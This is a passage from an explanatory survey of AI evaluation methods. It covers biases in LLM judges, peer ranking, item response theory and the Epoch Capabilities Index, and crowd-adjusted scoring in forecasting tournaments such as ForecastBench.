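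Better models aren't necessarily misled less by faulty code. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that models that wrote a larger number of effective tests from corrected code also tended to write more misguided tests from faulty code, with a correlation of 0.90 across models. Some of that could arise because some models write more tests overall, but the correlation between the proportions of effective and misguided tests was still 0.72. Stronger models may write tests that follow the given code more closely, including its faults.

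Developers often judge a test suite by its *coverage*, the share of the program's code that the tests run. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example of how this can mislead, in which a model mistook a fault for intended behaviour and wrote a test that required it. Such a test raises coverage because it runs the faulty line, but it would fail if someone fixed the fault.

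### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

Some tasks have too many valid answers for anyone to write a complete answer key. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied one such task at the National University of Singapore in *Beyond Consensus*. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each then graded all the feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models.

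Most judges recognised more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5 percent, but recognised only 83.8 percent of the valid feedback. The prompt attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant, which may have encouraged the judges to approve it.

Overall accuracy hides the problem because only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid. A judge that approved everything would be right 92.5 percent of the time. A judge that recognised 96 percent of valid feedback and caught 25 percent of invalid feedback would be right 90.7 percent of the time.

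Such a judge also shrinks the differences between models. The experts labelled 95.4 percent of Claude Opus 3's feedback valid, compared with 86.5 percent of GPT-4's. The judge would accept 95.0 percent of Claude Opus 3's feedback as valid and 93.2 percent of GPT-4's. It would still rank the two models correctly, but the gap would fall from 8.9 points to 1.9, and a small amount of favouritism could reverse the order.

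Majority voting among the fourteen judges didn't help, catching only 19.2 percent of the invalid feedback. The judges unanimously approved more than a quarter of it (Jain and colleagues give both 26 and 29 percent). If each judge had independently approved 75 percent of it, they would have unanimously approved only about 2 percent. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected raised the share caught to 30.9 percent, but the researchers needed the human labels to choose that threshold.

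Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried to improve a panel of five judges by having a model rewrite the clauses in the grading instructions on which the judges differed most. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65, while their agreement with human experts stayed at about 0.50 (the two measures use different scales). Rewriting the same number of less disputed clauses did not change agreement among the judges and gave slightly higher agreement with the experts, 0.52, though chance could explain that difference.

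On two other datasets, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. Disagreement can show which clauses are unclear, but not which reading the human experts intended. An editor without that information may move all the judges to the same wrong reading.

### Self-preference

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own answers higher than they deserve. It is hard to measure because the judge's own answers may be better than the others.

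Recent findings conflict on how common self-preference is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and every one favoured its own, including two Qwen models whose answers the eight judges together placed last. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the raw difference between a judge's marks for itself and for others ranged from 1.09 points in its own favour to 0.90 points against, and the apparent self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for other factors.

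A judge may favor answers from its own model family because they are better, so the level of support alone doesn't measure bias. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four model families compared pairs of answers from the same four families, though no judge saw its own answers. The difference between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others had a 0.95 correlation with the families' general quality. By this measure, the Qwen judge looked strongly biased because Qwen's answers were good, and the Yi judge looked neutral because Yi's were weak.

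Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the candidate fixed and changed the judge. Yi's answers won 49.7 percent of their comparisons under the Yi judge but 42.1 percent under the other judges, counting ties as half a win. All four families scored higher, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, when the judge came from the same family. The gain remained when the researchers used human verdicts to control for quality.

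The size of the gain depends on how one counts inconsistent verdicts. In 55 percent of cases, a judge chose a different winner when the two answers swapped places, and the researchers counted these as ties. The average gain was 6.7 points with these ties included and 21 points among the consistent verdicts alone, but the consistent verdicts are a selected group, and some judges appear in it much more often than others.

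Familiarity may explain much of this favouritism. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it, per token, as text from other families. Adjusting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61 percent. This doesn't establish that familiarity causes the favouritism, because predictable text may also be better.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) examines a different explanation. A judge that got a question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, and so vote more or less at random. Some of those votes will go to its own wrong answer and look like self-preference. The researchers therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much less often the judge voted for the replacement than for its own answer.

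On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, Qwen 2.5 7B voted for its own inferior answers 37.6 percent of the time. Subtracting the rate at which it voted for other models' inferior answers left 4.9 points. This remainder grew with size among the larger Qwen models, reaching 11.9 points for the 32B model. A panel of three other models decided which AlpacaEval answers were inferior, so the correction partly relies on a consensus key. Across the four earlier studies that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, about half of the self-preference results lost statistical significance after correction.

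This control separates a judge's preference for its own answers from its approval of other wrong answers, but an evaluator has to worry about both. If a judge approves another model's wrong answer because the judge would have made the same mistake, Roytburg and colleagues' method subtracts that approval as ordinary uncertainty, although the other model still gets an undeserved mark.

### Judges whose errors resemble the contestant's

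Leaderboard organisers often deal with self-preference by leaving the judge out of the ranking. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tests whether this is enough, using 9 judges, 39 contestants and 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. Each contestant answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once as free response. The multiple-choice answers showed how accurate each contestant was and how closely its answers resembled each judge's. Each judge then marked the free responses without an answer key.

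The measure of similarity, called CAPA, asks how much more often two models agree than independent models of the same accuracy would:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement on a question is the probability that the two models pick the same option, if each picks at random according to the probabilities it assigns. These values are then averaged over all questions. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities the two models give the correct option, and every question has *n* options, then

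chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(n − 1)

If two models are each right 60 percent of the time on ten-option questions, their chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/9, or about 0.38. The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. If the models actually agree on 65 percent of questions, κ is (0.65 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or about 0.44. Independent models would have a κ of 0.

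The judges' marks had an average correlation of 0.84 with the contestants' similarity to the judge. Much of this reflects accuracy, because weak contestants resemble a strong judge less. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 and statistically significant for all nine judges. It was generally lower for larger judges, at 0.60 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.42 for Qwen 2.5 72B.

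In one case, the order of two models under a model grader was the reverse of their order on the multiple-choice version. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71 percent of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the multiple-choice version, Llama 3.1 70B got 51 percent correct and Qwen 2.5 7B got 41 percent.

A judge without an answer key has to rely on what it would have answered, so it favors a model that shares its mistakes over an equally accurate one that makes different mistakes. The data are correlational, and two similar models might share a style as well as errors. But Krumdick and colleagues' experiment supports the explanation. Giving judges a correct answer removed most of their difficulty in grading questions they couldn't answer, and it reduced the difference between how leniently they graded their own responses and those of others.

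Judges also have less opportunity to favour their own output when answers are easy to check. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), two judges labelled 1,770 results that a program could also score by matching text. They agreed with the program 96.6 and 95.9 percent of the time, and excluding each judge's own output barely changed these rates.

### Ranking by peers

In peer-ranking systems, the models being evaluated replace the single judge. Each model answers the questions and grades the others' answers. Some systems then give more weight to grades from models that score well, recalculate the scores, and repeat until the ranking settles.

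*PiCO* (2024) justifies the weighting with a "consistency assumption" that better models both answer and grade more accurately. Its program sets the weights to match the models' scores as closely as possible, and removes the lowest-scoring graders one at a time until 60 percent are gone. *UPME* (2025) applies the same assumption to models that also process images.

A simplified example shows how this affects a shared error. Five models answer 100 questions. Models A, B and C share a misconception and give the same wrong answers to 30 of them, while D and E answer all 100 correctly. Each model grades the others and approves the answers that match its own.

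| How the votes count | Score of A, B and C | Score of D and E |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 100% |
| Equal votes | 85% | 77.5% |
| Votes weighted by score, repeated until stable | 85.8% | 76.9% |
| D and E removed as graders | 100% | 70% |

With equal votes, A gets full marks from B and C and 70 percent from D and E, which averages 85 percent. D gets 70 percent from A, B and C and full marks from E, which averages 77.5 percent, so the ranking is already wrong. Weighting the votes by score widens the gap a little. Removing the lowest-scoring graders leaves none with the right answers, which widens the gap a lot and makes the final scores the exact reverse of the true ones.

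If A, B and C are instead right on those 30 questions and D and E share the mistake, every vote stays the same, but the last row of scores is exactly correct. Weighting therefore improves accuracy when the majority is right, but it also gives the majority more influence when it is wrong.

In an experiment supporting the weighting, *UPME* gave more weight to the models that scored higher on human-made benchmarks. This produced a ranking closer to the human one than reversing the weights did. The result supports the idea that better models are better graders. But because the benchmarks supplied outside answers, the experiment doesn't test whether a group of models can identify its better members without an answer key.

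### How far good rankings answer the objection

Some peer-ranking results match outside measures well, which supports the method. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write 420 questions, answer all of them and grade one another with equal votes. The same models then graded answers to two public tests with known answers. Peer scores correlated at 0.90 with accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, and at 0.87 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On TruthfulQA, the scores the models gave themselves correlated at only 0.54 with accuracy.

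TruthfulQA is a fairly hard test for peer grading, because its questions tend to draw the same false beliefs from people and models. But it has been public since 2021, and Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that the models' familiarity with such tests may have raised the correlations.

The high correlations are good evidence that peers can distinguish strong models from weak ones. They provide little evidence about whether the absolute scores are accurate, because an error shared by all the models would raise every score equally. They also provide little evidence about how accurately a better model would be scored when it is right and its peers are wrong.

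One of the researchers rated answers from all twelve models to the models' own questions by hand. Across 540 individual answers, these ratings correlated at 0.52 with the peer scores. That isn't directly comparable with 0.90, because averaging over hundreds of questions removes much of the noise in single marks. The researcher also rated about 90 percent of the answers at 7 out of 10 or better, leaving little variation to predict.

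The researcher found 57 weak answers, of which 34 contained incorrect or incomplete information about current events. In 11 of these, the model had accepted a false premise about a conference. The graders had no web access, so a grader that also accepted the premise could not detect the mistake.

In *LEXam* (2025), three experts marked 50 law exam answers from 0 to 10. For each expert, the researchers checked whether that expert's marks or those of an ensemble of model judges were closer to the average of the other two experts' marks. The ensemble was closer in all three comparisons, and the researchers concluded that it could replace a human expert on open questions.

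A judge with a constant bias can do well on this test if its marks are consistent. Suppose each expert's marks vary randomly around the correct mark with a variance of 4, which is a standard deviation of 2 points. The average of two experts then has a variance of 2, and the third expert's mean squared distance from it is 4 + 2 = 6. A judge that always marks 1.5 points too high, with no random variation, has a mean squared distance of 1.5² + 2 = 4.25, so it is closer on average than the third expert. Averaging the marks of more experts would reduce their random error but not the judge's bias.

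Both results support using a model as a judge to rank models roughly or to replace one inconsistent human marker. They don't resolve the objection about shared errors, because a judge can pass both tests and still accept the wrong answers that it and the contestants have in common.

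## Question difficulty estimated from the contestants' own results

Estimating a question's difficulty from the contestants' own results can distort an evaluation, because a weakness they share can make the question look harder than it is. This can happen even if the answer key and marking contain no errors.

### Ability minus difficulty

Most of these methods come from *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for educational tests. In the simplest one, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the test-taker's ability θ minus the item's difficulty b:

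P(correct) = σ(θ − b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent. It is 73 percent when ability is one unit higher, 88 percent when two units higher, and 27 percent when one unit lower. A common extension multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by a slope, which describes how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

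As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a program estimates ability and difficulty together. It searches for the values of both that make the table of right and wrong answers most probable.

Evaluators estimate item difficulty because plain averages mislead when contestants answer different items. Suppose a strong system with ability 2 takes only items of difficulty 1, while a weak system with ability 0 takes only items of difficulty −1. Each system's ability is one unit above the difficulty of its items, so both score 73 percent. On items of difficulty 0, the strong system would score 88 percent and the weak one 50 percent.

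In one simulation in Kang's *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), eight security products faced six kinds of attack, but a third of the product-attack pairs were missing and some products faced mostly easy attacks. The ranking by average score had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, and a product that had faced mostly sophisticated attacks fell from second place to fifth. Item response theory recovered the true ranking exactly. Across 150 combinations of missing data and difficulty range, the mean correlation between its ranking and the true one never fell below 0.993.

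Kang generated the data from the same formula that the method then fitted, so the simulation shows how well the method works when its assumptions hold. Each attack had the same difficulty for every product, so the simulation could not represent a shared weakness.

### What is arbitrary in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the version with a slope, σ(α(C − D)), to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI says it uses 41 of them. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, both have a difficulty of about 145, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI, while a model with a capability of 150 should score 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

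The scores don't determine the scale's origin or unit. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them, and so the predicted scores, unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, fixed both the origin and the unit by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The current index instead sets the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 20 points. These choices affect the numbers but not the order of the models or the relative size of the gaps between them.

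The order of the capability scores is more certain than the relative size of the gaps between them. According to Epoch AI, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the spacing. Ho and colleagues supported this objection when they replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent and found that it fitted the scores equally well. A rise from 50 to 73 percent represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 73 to 88 percent on the S-shaped curve, but about one and a half times the gain on the straight line.

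### How a shared blind spot disappears

Suppose three models answer 100 questions, 20 of which ask for the time shown on a picture of a clock. None of the models can read clocks.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Fitted difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 easier questions | 50% | 73% | 88% | 0 |
| 40 harder questions | 27% | 50% | 73% | 1 |
| 20 clock questions | 0% | 0% | 0% | As high as the program allows |
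| Fitted ability | 0 | 1 | 2 | |

The row of zeros for the clock questions provides no information about the models, because a higher difficulty always fits it better, whatever the models' abilities are. Removing these questions would therefore leave the three abilities the same. The output would also be the same if the pictures were too blurred for anyone to read.

Before ranking contestants, analysts often remove questions that all of them solved or all of them failed. *EIP* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this when it ranks 30 models on 35,550 questions. It uses a related method, in which models earn credit for solving difficult questions and questions are rated harder when competent models fail them. Only 2 percent of the questions were excluded, but shared blind spots could be more common than that, because one lucky guess is enough to keep a multiple-choice question in the analysis.

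The index has only one score per benchmark, so it absorbs a blind spot less completely. Suppose the three models would score 50, 73 and 88 percent on a benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1, but a shared defect lowers each score by a fifth, to 40, 58 and 70 percent. Without changing any model's ability, raising the difficulty to 0.58 and lowering the slope to 0.64 reproduces all three lowered scores to within two points, a gap that would be easy to mistake for noise.

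A weakness that only some models have is easier to find, because their scores differ from the predictions. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Several Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. These gaps show how the companies' models differ from each other, but they don't reveal weaknesses that all the models share.

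Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them. At scores near zero, the curve is so flat that tiny differences in score imply large differences in difficulty. On a benchmark with a curve as steep as ARC-AGI's, a score of 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent raises the implied difficulty by 11 index points, more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The problem is likely to be worse for benchmarks whose designers chose questions because models had failed them.

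### Adding people to the scale

Human results can expose a weakness that models share, because some tests are easy for people and hard for models. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* treated groups of people as additional models in Ho and colleagues' data. With all the benchmarks included, average people were rated more capable than skilled generalists and experts with PhDs.

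One cause was that the groups had taken different tests. Most of the average people's scores came from common-sense benchmarks. Average people scored 84 percent on SimpleBench, and three volunteers scored 100 percent on a test of visual physics. Models had done poorly on these tests, so good scores on them counted for a lot. The generalists' scores came almost entirely from difficult scientific tests, such as GPQA Diamond, where they scored 22 percent. The formula is meant to correct for differences in difficulty between tests, but the difficulties it used here were right for models and wrong for people.

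The lab then removed eight of the 38 benchmarks because their designers had meant them to be easy for people. This restored the expected order, with average people at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54 and domain experts at 2.54, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On this scale, the leading models passed the experts in 2025. That conclusion applies only to technical and scientific tests, since the lab had excluded the tests on which people have the clearest advantage.

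Missing data also contributed, since most of the human groups had only two to four scores each. In another experiment, the lab kept all the benchmarks and gave experts and generalists an assumed score of 100 percent wherever average people scored above 90 percent. Most of the expert groups then moved above the average people, who still ranked higher than they should have. The lab thinks that scores for average people on hard tests would probably correct the remaining errors in the order of the human groups. Those scores still wouldn't make common-sense tests equally hard for people and models.

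### Model difficulty against human difficulty

Several studies compare the two kinds of difficulty question by question. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used exam questions whose difficulty came from real students, including 667 from the US medical licensing exam that more than 300 medical students had each tried. Over 20 models estimated how hard the questions were for students, and their estimates had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the real difficulties. The average ranged from 0.13 for the medical questions to 0.41 for SAT mathematics.

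Li and colleagues then had the models answer the questions and fitted a Rasch model to their results. The resulting difficulties matched the students' even less well than the models' estimates had. Many questions that students found hard were trivial for the models. This may exaggerate the disagreement, because questions that nearly every model solves can't be ranked by difficulty from the results. Twenty-odd models are also a very small sample. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that difficulties estimated from tens or even hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples.

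Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, had far more test-takers, using published results from over 4,000 models on each of six datasets. They compared the fitted difficulties with features that people associate with hard questions, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of steps in the solution. Most of the correlations were close to zero. The highest were 0.56 for answer length in MATH and 0.49 for the number of steps in GSM8K, but the correlation for the number of steps in MATH was −0.08.

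The measure of human difficulty in this comparison is weak, because a question with a long answer isn't necessarily hard for people, and the features don't consistently agree with each other. Li and colleagues have better human data, though their model data is weaker than Kordi and colleagues', and both groups find that human difficulty poorly matches model difficulty. Kordi and colleagues' difficulty estimates do predict how other models will perform. Qwen3 models, which weren't used to fit the estimates, were less accurate at each higher level of difficulty.

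Zhang and colleagues report much better agreement. Twenty people judged which question was harder in each of 70 pairs, and the method matched the majority's choice in 90 percent of them. Their judgments are opinions about difficulty, which may differ from how often people get the questions wrong. A Rasch model agreed with the majority on 50 percent of pairs, and a simple count of how many models missed each question agreed on 63 percent. This gap looks odd, because the two methods should put the questions in the same order, apart from ties, when every model answers every question. The Rasch fit may have been poor, or ties may have affected the result.

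Models and people can also respond differently to the same increase in difficulty. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), five French speakers answered trivia questions on the six topics where models scored highest and the six where they scored lowest. On the lowest-scoring topics, people did better than the models, and their scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed near chance at every level. Choosing topics by the models' scores favours people on those topics, but it doesn't explain why the models did about as badly on beginner questions as on expert ones.

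A difficulty scale based on human results can also hide a weakness that the humans share. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models were generally more accurate on puzzles that more people solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts got wrong. A scale based only on the human answers would have ranked these puzzles as the hardest.

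### Comparing systems that never took the same test

Item response theory can also compare two systems with no test in common if other systems' results link their tests. In this example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and the scores in brackets are predictions.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | (50%) |
| Model B | (73%) | 50% |
| Model C | 50% | 27% |

Model C's scores imply that benchmark 2 is one unit harder than benchmark 1. Model A's capability is one unit above benchmark 1's difficulty, and model B's capability equals benchmark 2's difficulty, so A and B are equally capable. The fit also estimates the two missing scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of their table was empty.

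The comparison assumes that performance on both benchmarks depends on a single ability, so that if one benchmark is harder for C, it is harder for A and B by the same amount. If C did badly on benchmark 2 only because of a defect that B doesn't have, benchmark 2 may be no harder for B than benchmark 1, in which case A is really a full unit better. Using hundreds of linking models would not correct the mistake if they all had C's defect.

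Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predict missing scores from two numbers per model. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23.3 percent of the possible model-benchmark pairs. When they hid some of these scores and predicted them from the rest, the median error was 4.6 percentage points. The median error was 4.8 points for 27 newly released models, when they used five known scores for each and only older data from other models.

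That is accurate enough to give a developer a rough idea of a model's score, but half the errors are larger, and the gaps between leading models can be smaller. Zeng and Papailiopoulos could test their predictions only against published scores, which mostly cover popular models and benchmarks. They also say that running a benchmark can reveal where a model fails, which a predicted score can't. A prediction is based on the pattern across other models, so an unusual defect or strength remains hidden until someone runs the test.

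Newer methods reduce the error but still have that limitation. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) also uses the models' earlier answers to individual questions, which lowers the error in predicted scores by up to 28 percent.

### Inferring how long a task takes people

The evaluation organisation METR measures AI progress by how long the tasks that a model completes 50 percent of the time take humans. Timing people is expensive, so Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, try to infer the times from models' results. They estimated task difficulties from results on several benchmarks and compared them with the human times for METR's 170 tasks. Human time increased by a factor of about 2.3 with each extra unit of difficulty, and this relationship explained 81 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the times.

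Liu and colleagues then predicted times for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges with recorded human solving times. For 92.3 percent of the tasks, the prediction was between half and twice the recorded time. The predictions were more accurate than estimates from GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. They explained only 45 percent of the variation, so they were better for estimating roughly how long a task takes than for determining which of two similar tasks takes longer.

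METR's timings give the scale an outside reference, much like an anchor set, but most of METR's tasks involve software. If a task takes people a minute but most models fail it, the formula will estimate that it takes people a long time. Liu and colleagues excluded every task that no model had solved, so the Cybench test couldn't show the most extreme cases. The exclusion was reasonable because the difficulty of an unsolved task has no reliable upper limit.

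Ho and colleagues found a similar relationship for whole models, whose capability scores explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's task lengths. This is weaker evidence that the scale measures human effort, because newer models score higher on both, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years will be closely correlated.

### What happens when the contestants change

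If the assumptions of item response theory hold, a question's difficulty doesn't depend on who takes the test, apart from the choice of the scale's origin and unit. Researchers often check this by splitting the contestants at random. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated the difficulty of 14,042 questions twice, using a different random group of 500 models each time, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992. Zhang and colleagues removed 15 of their 30 models at random, and the new order of the questions still correlated with the original at 0.94 on average.

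These checks show that the estimates contain little random noise. They can't detect a shared blind spot, because two random halves of the same group will both have it.

Changing the kind of contestant has a much larger effect. When Zhang and colleagues used only large models, 58 percent of the questions came out as "overly easy". With only small or only medium-sized models, more than 30 percent came out as "impossible". When they combined all sizes, fewer than 3 percent fell at either extreme. Agreement with the human majority was 90 percent for the mixed group and between 39 and 64 percent for groups of a single size.

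A group also has to vary enough in ability. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) discusses using language models in place of students to try out new exam questions. If the simulated students are too alike, nearly all of them solve the easy questions, so the results can't show which of those questions is easiest. The estimated difficulties also span a narrower range than for real students.

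Adding new contestants can change the scores of existing ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index fits all its data together, so a model's score may shift slightly when other models are added, even if its own results stay the same. A new result changes the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, which changes how much credit every other model gets for its score there.

Suppose, in the clock example, that a model D lacks the blind spot the other models share. It performs like model B on the 80 ordinary questions but also gets 19 of the 20 clock questions right, so the difficulty of the clock questions can now be measured. D answers about 68 questions correctly in total, compared with 64 for model C. When everyone answers the same questions, a Rasch model ranks them by their totals. It therefore gives D the highest overall ability, even though D's only advantage over B is reading clocks and C is better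 than D on everything else.

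## Forecasting tournaments scored against the crowd

In a forecasting tournament, people or models estimate the probability of future events. The outcomes don't depend on the forecasts, so researchers can later check a crowd-based baseline against what happened. But entrants often answer different questions, and some questions take years to resolve. Organisers therefore use the crowd's forecasts to adjust for question difficulty, fill gaps and score questions that are still open.

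### The Brier score and its adjustment

Most tournaments measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. The score is *strictly proper*, which means forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. Some tournaments add the squared distances for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.

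Forecasters can still lower their average by avoiding hard questions. Someone who knows an event's exact probability, q, can expect a score of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for a coin toss but only 0.0475 for an event with a 5 percent chance. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster with an average of 0.09 should skip every event with a probability between 10 and 90 percent, even if they know it exactly.

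In the Good Judgment Project, a research tournament on world politics, participants chose their own questions. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) reports that more than 4,300 people made forecasts on over 300 events in three years, and that almost 66 percent of the possible forecasts were missing. An item response model fitted to those three years predicted participants' fourth-year Brier scores better than their earlier Brier scores did, which suggests that accounting for the questions helps.

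Tournaments usually make a simpler correction:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question

A question's difficulty is typically the crowd's own score on it. If everyone gives 90 percent to an event that doesn't happen, each raw score is a poor 0.81, but the difficulty is also 0.81, so each adjusted score is zero.

Adjusting scores against the crowd is fair if an event really had a 90 percent chance and everyone was unlucky, but it hides a failure if everyone made the same mistake. It takes many outcomes to tell which happened. Suppose a crowd gives 90 percent to each of 100 events. If 90 of them happen, the average Brier score is 0.09, and if only 60 happen, it is 0.33. The raw scores show the overconfidence in the second case, but the adjusted scores average zero in both.

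Unlike a consensus key, this adjustment rewards a forecaster who is right when the crowd is wrong. Someone who gave 30 percent to the event that everyone else put at 90 percent has a raw score of 0.09 and an adjusted score of −0.72. The adjustment removes the shared mistake from the crowd's scores but gives the dissenter full credit for avoiding it.

Other tournaments also score forecasters against the crowd, in different ways. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the Peer score averages zero across the forecasters on every question, however good or bad the group is. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score of a local crowd, defined as the median of the last 11 forecasts from different people.

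Subtracting the crowd's score can change the ranking only when entrants have answered different questions. If they all answer the same ones, everyone loses the same amount. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, checked this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found identical rankings with and without the subtraction.

### How ForecastBench uses the crowd

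ForecastBench now releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half are market questions from four forecasting platforms, and the rest are about public data, such as share prices or the number of riots in a country. The overall score is the average of the scores on the two halves.

For market questions, the organisers supply the crowd's forecast as it stood ten days before the deadline. Karger and colleagues justify scoring open questions against the crowd's latest forecast by noting that crowd forecasts tend to get closer to the truth as the resolution date approaches.

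In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on market questions improved from 0.133 to 0.107 when its prompt included the crowd's forecast. Its score on data questions was 0.138 with or without the extra information. Some of the market questions were still open, so part of the gain may come from being closer to the crowd's later forecast rather than to the outcome.

The organisers have run two leaderboards that measure the difficulty of market questions differently. On the tournament board, which allows tools and other aids, difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day of the deadline. On the baseline board, for models without such aids, a *two-way fixed-effects* model splits each score into a part for the forecaster and a part for the question:

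score of forecaster i on question j = overall average + α_i + γ_j + noise

The program estimates the forecasters' effects α and the questions' difficulties γ together from the entrants' results, as in item response theory. Dominus compared the difficulties published on five consecutive days. None of the 2,987 market questions had changed difficulty on the tournament board, but all of them had on the baseline board. The organisers told Dominus that the market price is the right reference for models with tools but not for models without them, and that they plan to retire the baseline board.

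The two methods score models differently when they all share a weakness. If every model fails a question that the market's traders forecast correctly, the baseline board rates the question as hard and removes most of the penalty. The tournament board rates it as easy, so the models get bad adjusted scores. But comparing models with the market only reveals errors that the traders don't share, and a model that copies the market price also copies the traders' errors.

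Data questions are scored with fixed effects on both boards because they have no market price. The superforecasters answered questions only in July 2024, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same ones. Bastani and colleagues say that the comparison between them therefore depends entirely on models that took part in between. On market questions, forecasters are compared through the market price instead, which assumes that a given lead over the market reflects the same skill in 2024 and 2026. If the markets became more accurate in those two years, the same lead would now take more skill.

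To support their method, the organisers ran a simulation in which they knew the forecasters' true ranking. According to Dominus, the difficulty-adjusted ranking correlated with the true one at 0.91, compared with 0.81 for a Peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. The simulation included cases where questions were hard for the market but not for the forecasters, or the reverse. This is good evidence for adjusting for difficulty when entrants answer different questions, but it concerns only the ranking.

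### An index that falls while the forecasts stay the same

The published scores use another scale, the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Perfect forecasts score 100 on the index, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 50. Calculating the index involves taking a square root, and adjusted scores can be negative, so the organisers first add a constant equal to the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions. A rise in this constant caused the 4.7-point fall in the superforecasters' index described earlier. The arithmetic below uses figures from Dominus.

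| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Market's average Brier score | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Sum of the two | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Superforecasters' published index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index for matching the market price | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The constant restores some of what the adjustment removed, because a run of bad market forecasts lowers everyone's index. But a run of unpredictable events also lowers everyone's index, and the index alone doesn't show which of the two caused the drop.

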